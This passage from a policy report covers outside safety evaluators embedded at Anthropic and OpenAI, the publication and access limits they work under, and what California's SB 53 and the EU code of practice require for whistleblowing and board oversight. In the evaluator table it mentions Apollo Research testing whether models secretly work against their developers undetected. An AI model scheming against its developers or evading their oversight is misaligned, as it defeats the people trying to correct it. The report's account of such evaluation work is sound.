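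The reviews will normally arrive after the executives have made their decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but it has not promised to do so. The Trust also needs a reason to ask for a review. The internal comments it receives with each report could provide that reason if the people who disagreed wrote down their objections.

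### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers have usually had to rely on what a company chose to tell them, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, where they can look for evidence themselves. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

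Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. METR could therefore miss internal dissent, such as advice against a launch, if it was in privileged correspondence with a company lawyer.

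Evaluators and companies had argued over the right to publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to working with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

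By mid-October Anthropic had agreed that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Constantin (2026) had reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to fix problems before findings came out. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if a finding bears on a launch, even a short delay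 could mean that the public learns of it after the release.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm some information from staff |
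| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's general terms; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

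Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but these arrangements fall short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot is due to start in early December and last six weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

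The rules about employees matter most for bringing out dissent. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that there are no agreed standards for such work yet.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This guards against publishing gossip and puts OpenAI on record about facts it might otherwise leave vague. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But an employee who objects to a launch would have to raise the objection through a process that OpenAI can observe. Few people may want to try after OpenAI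 dismissed three safety researchers over disputed contacts with outsiders. All three have criticised the new terms.

Thezvi welcomed the programme but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors are studying models and tests, so they could find a serious flaw in an evaluation without learning whether anyone had warned the executives about it. A second assessment by Transluce may come closer, since OpenAI and Transluce intend it to cover how evaluation results inform release decisions. They plan for it to last about eight weeks in early 2027.

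Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what the company refused. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a related safeguard. It states that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Statements like these make it harder for a company to hide an awkward finding without anyone noticing.

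Companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member who works there. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more complicated, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Thezvi thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work.

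Factions inside a company could also use evaluators for their own ends. A safety team that is losing an argument might steer evaluators towards the disputed test, and a launch team might cite a favourable report on one narrow question as if it covered the whole model. Publishing the evaluation's agreed scope makes this kind of misleading citation easier to spot.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

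Everything above depends on a company's consent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, argued that lawmakers should "trust but verify". It recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action over honest testing. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed about three months later, protects some employees but gives outside evaluators no safe harbour.

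SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter |
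|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Large developers must provide an internal channel and update the person who reported every month | No duty to provide an anonymous channel; the code lists anonymous staff surveys and active reporting channels as signs of a healthy risk culture |
| Information for directors | Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except those accused of wrongdoing | Someone, such as the head of internal audit, must give the supervising board assurance about how the company manages risk |
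| Responsibility for risk | The company must publish how it governs these risks and reviews assessments before deployment or extensive internal use, but it chooses who does this | The company must assign oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance; the executive in charge of support and monitoring may not also run research or product development |

The EU code deals with factions more directly. At least one executive responsible for risk must have no role in building or selling models, and companies must give those responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The second requirement resembles George's condition about equal resources. However, the executive may still report to a chief executive who wants a launch, and people can disagree about what counts as "enough".

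SB 53 gives some individual dissenters firmer rights. Its whistleblower section covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an evaluator would clearly qualify, but a product manager who noticed the same problem might not. The employee must also believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Someone who only thinks that a summary left out too many caveats would probably not meet the first test, but might meet the second, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

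Quarterly reports are also too slow for many releases. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. If an employee had filed an anonymous report during that time, the company could have met every deadline in SB 53 without showing it to the directors until after the launch. A company could avoid this by sending any report about a pending release to its directors immediately, which neither SB 53 nor the code requires.
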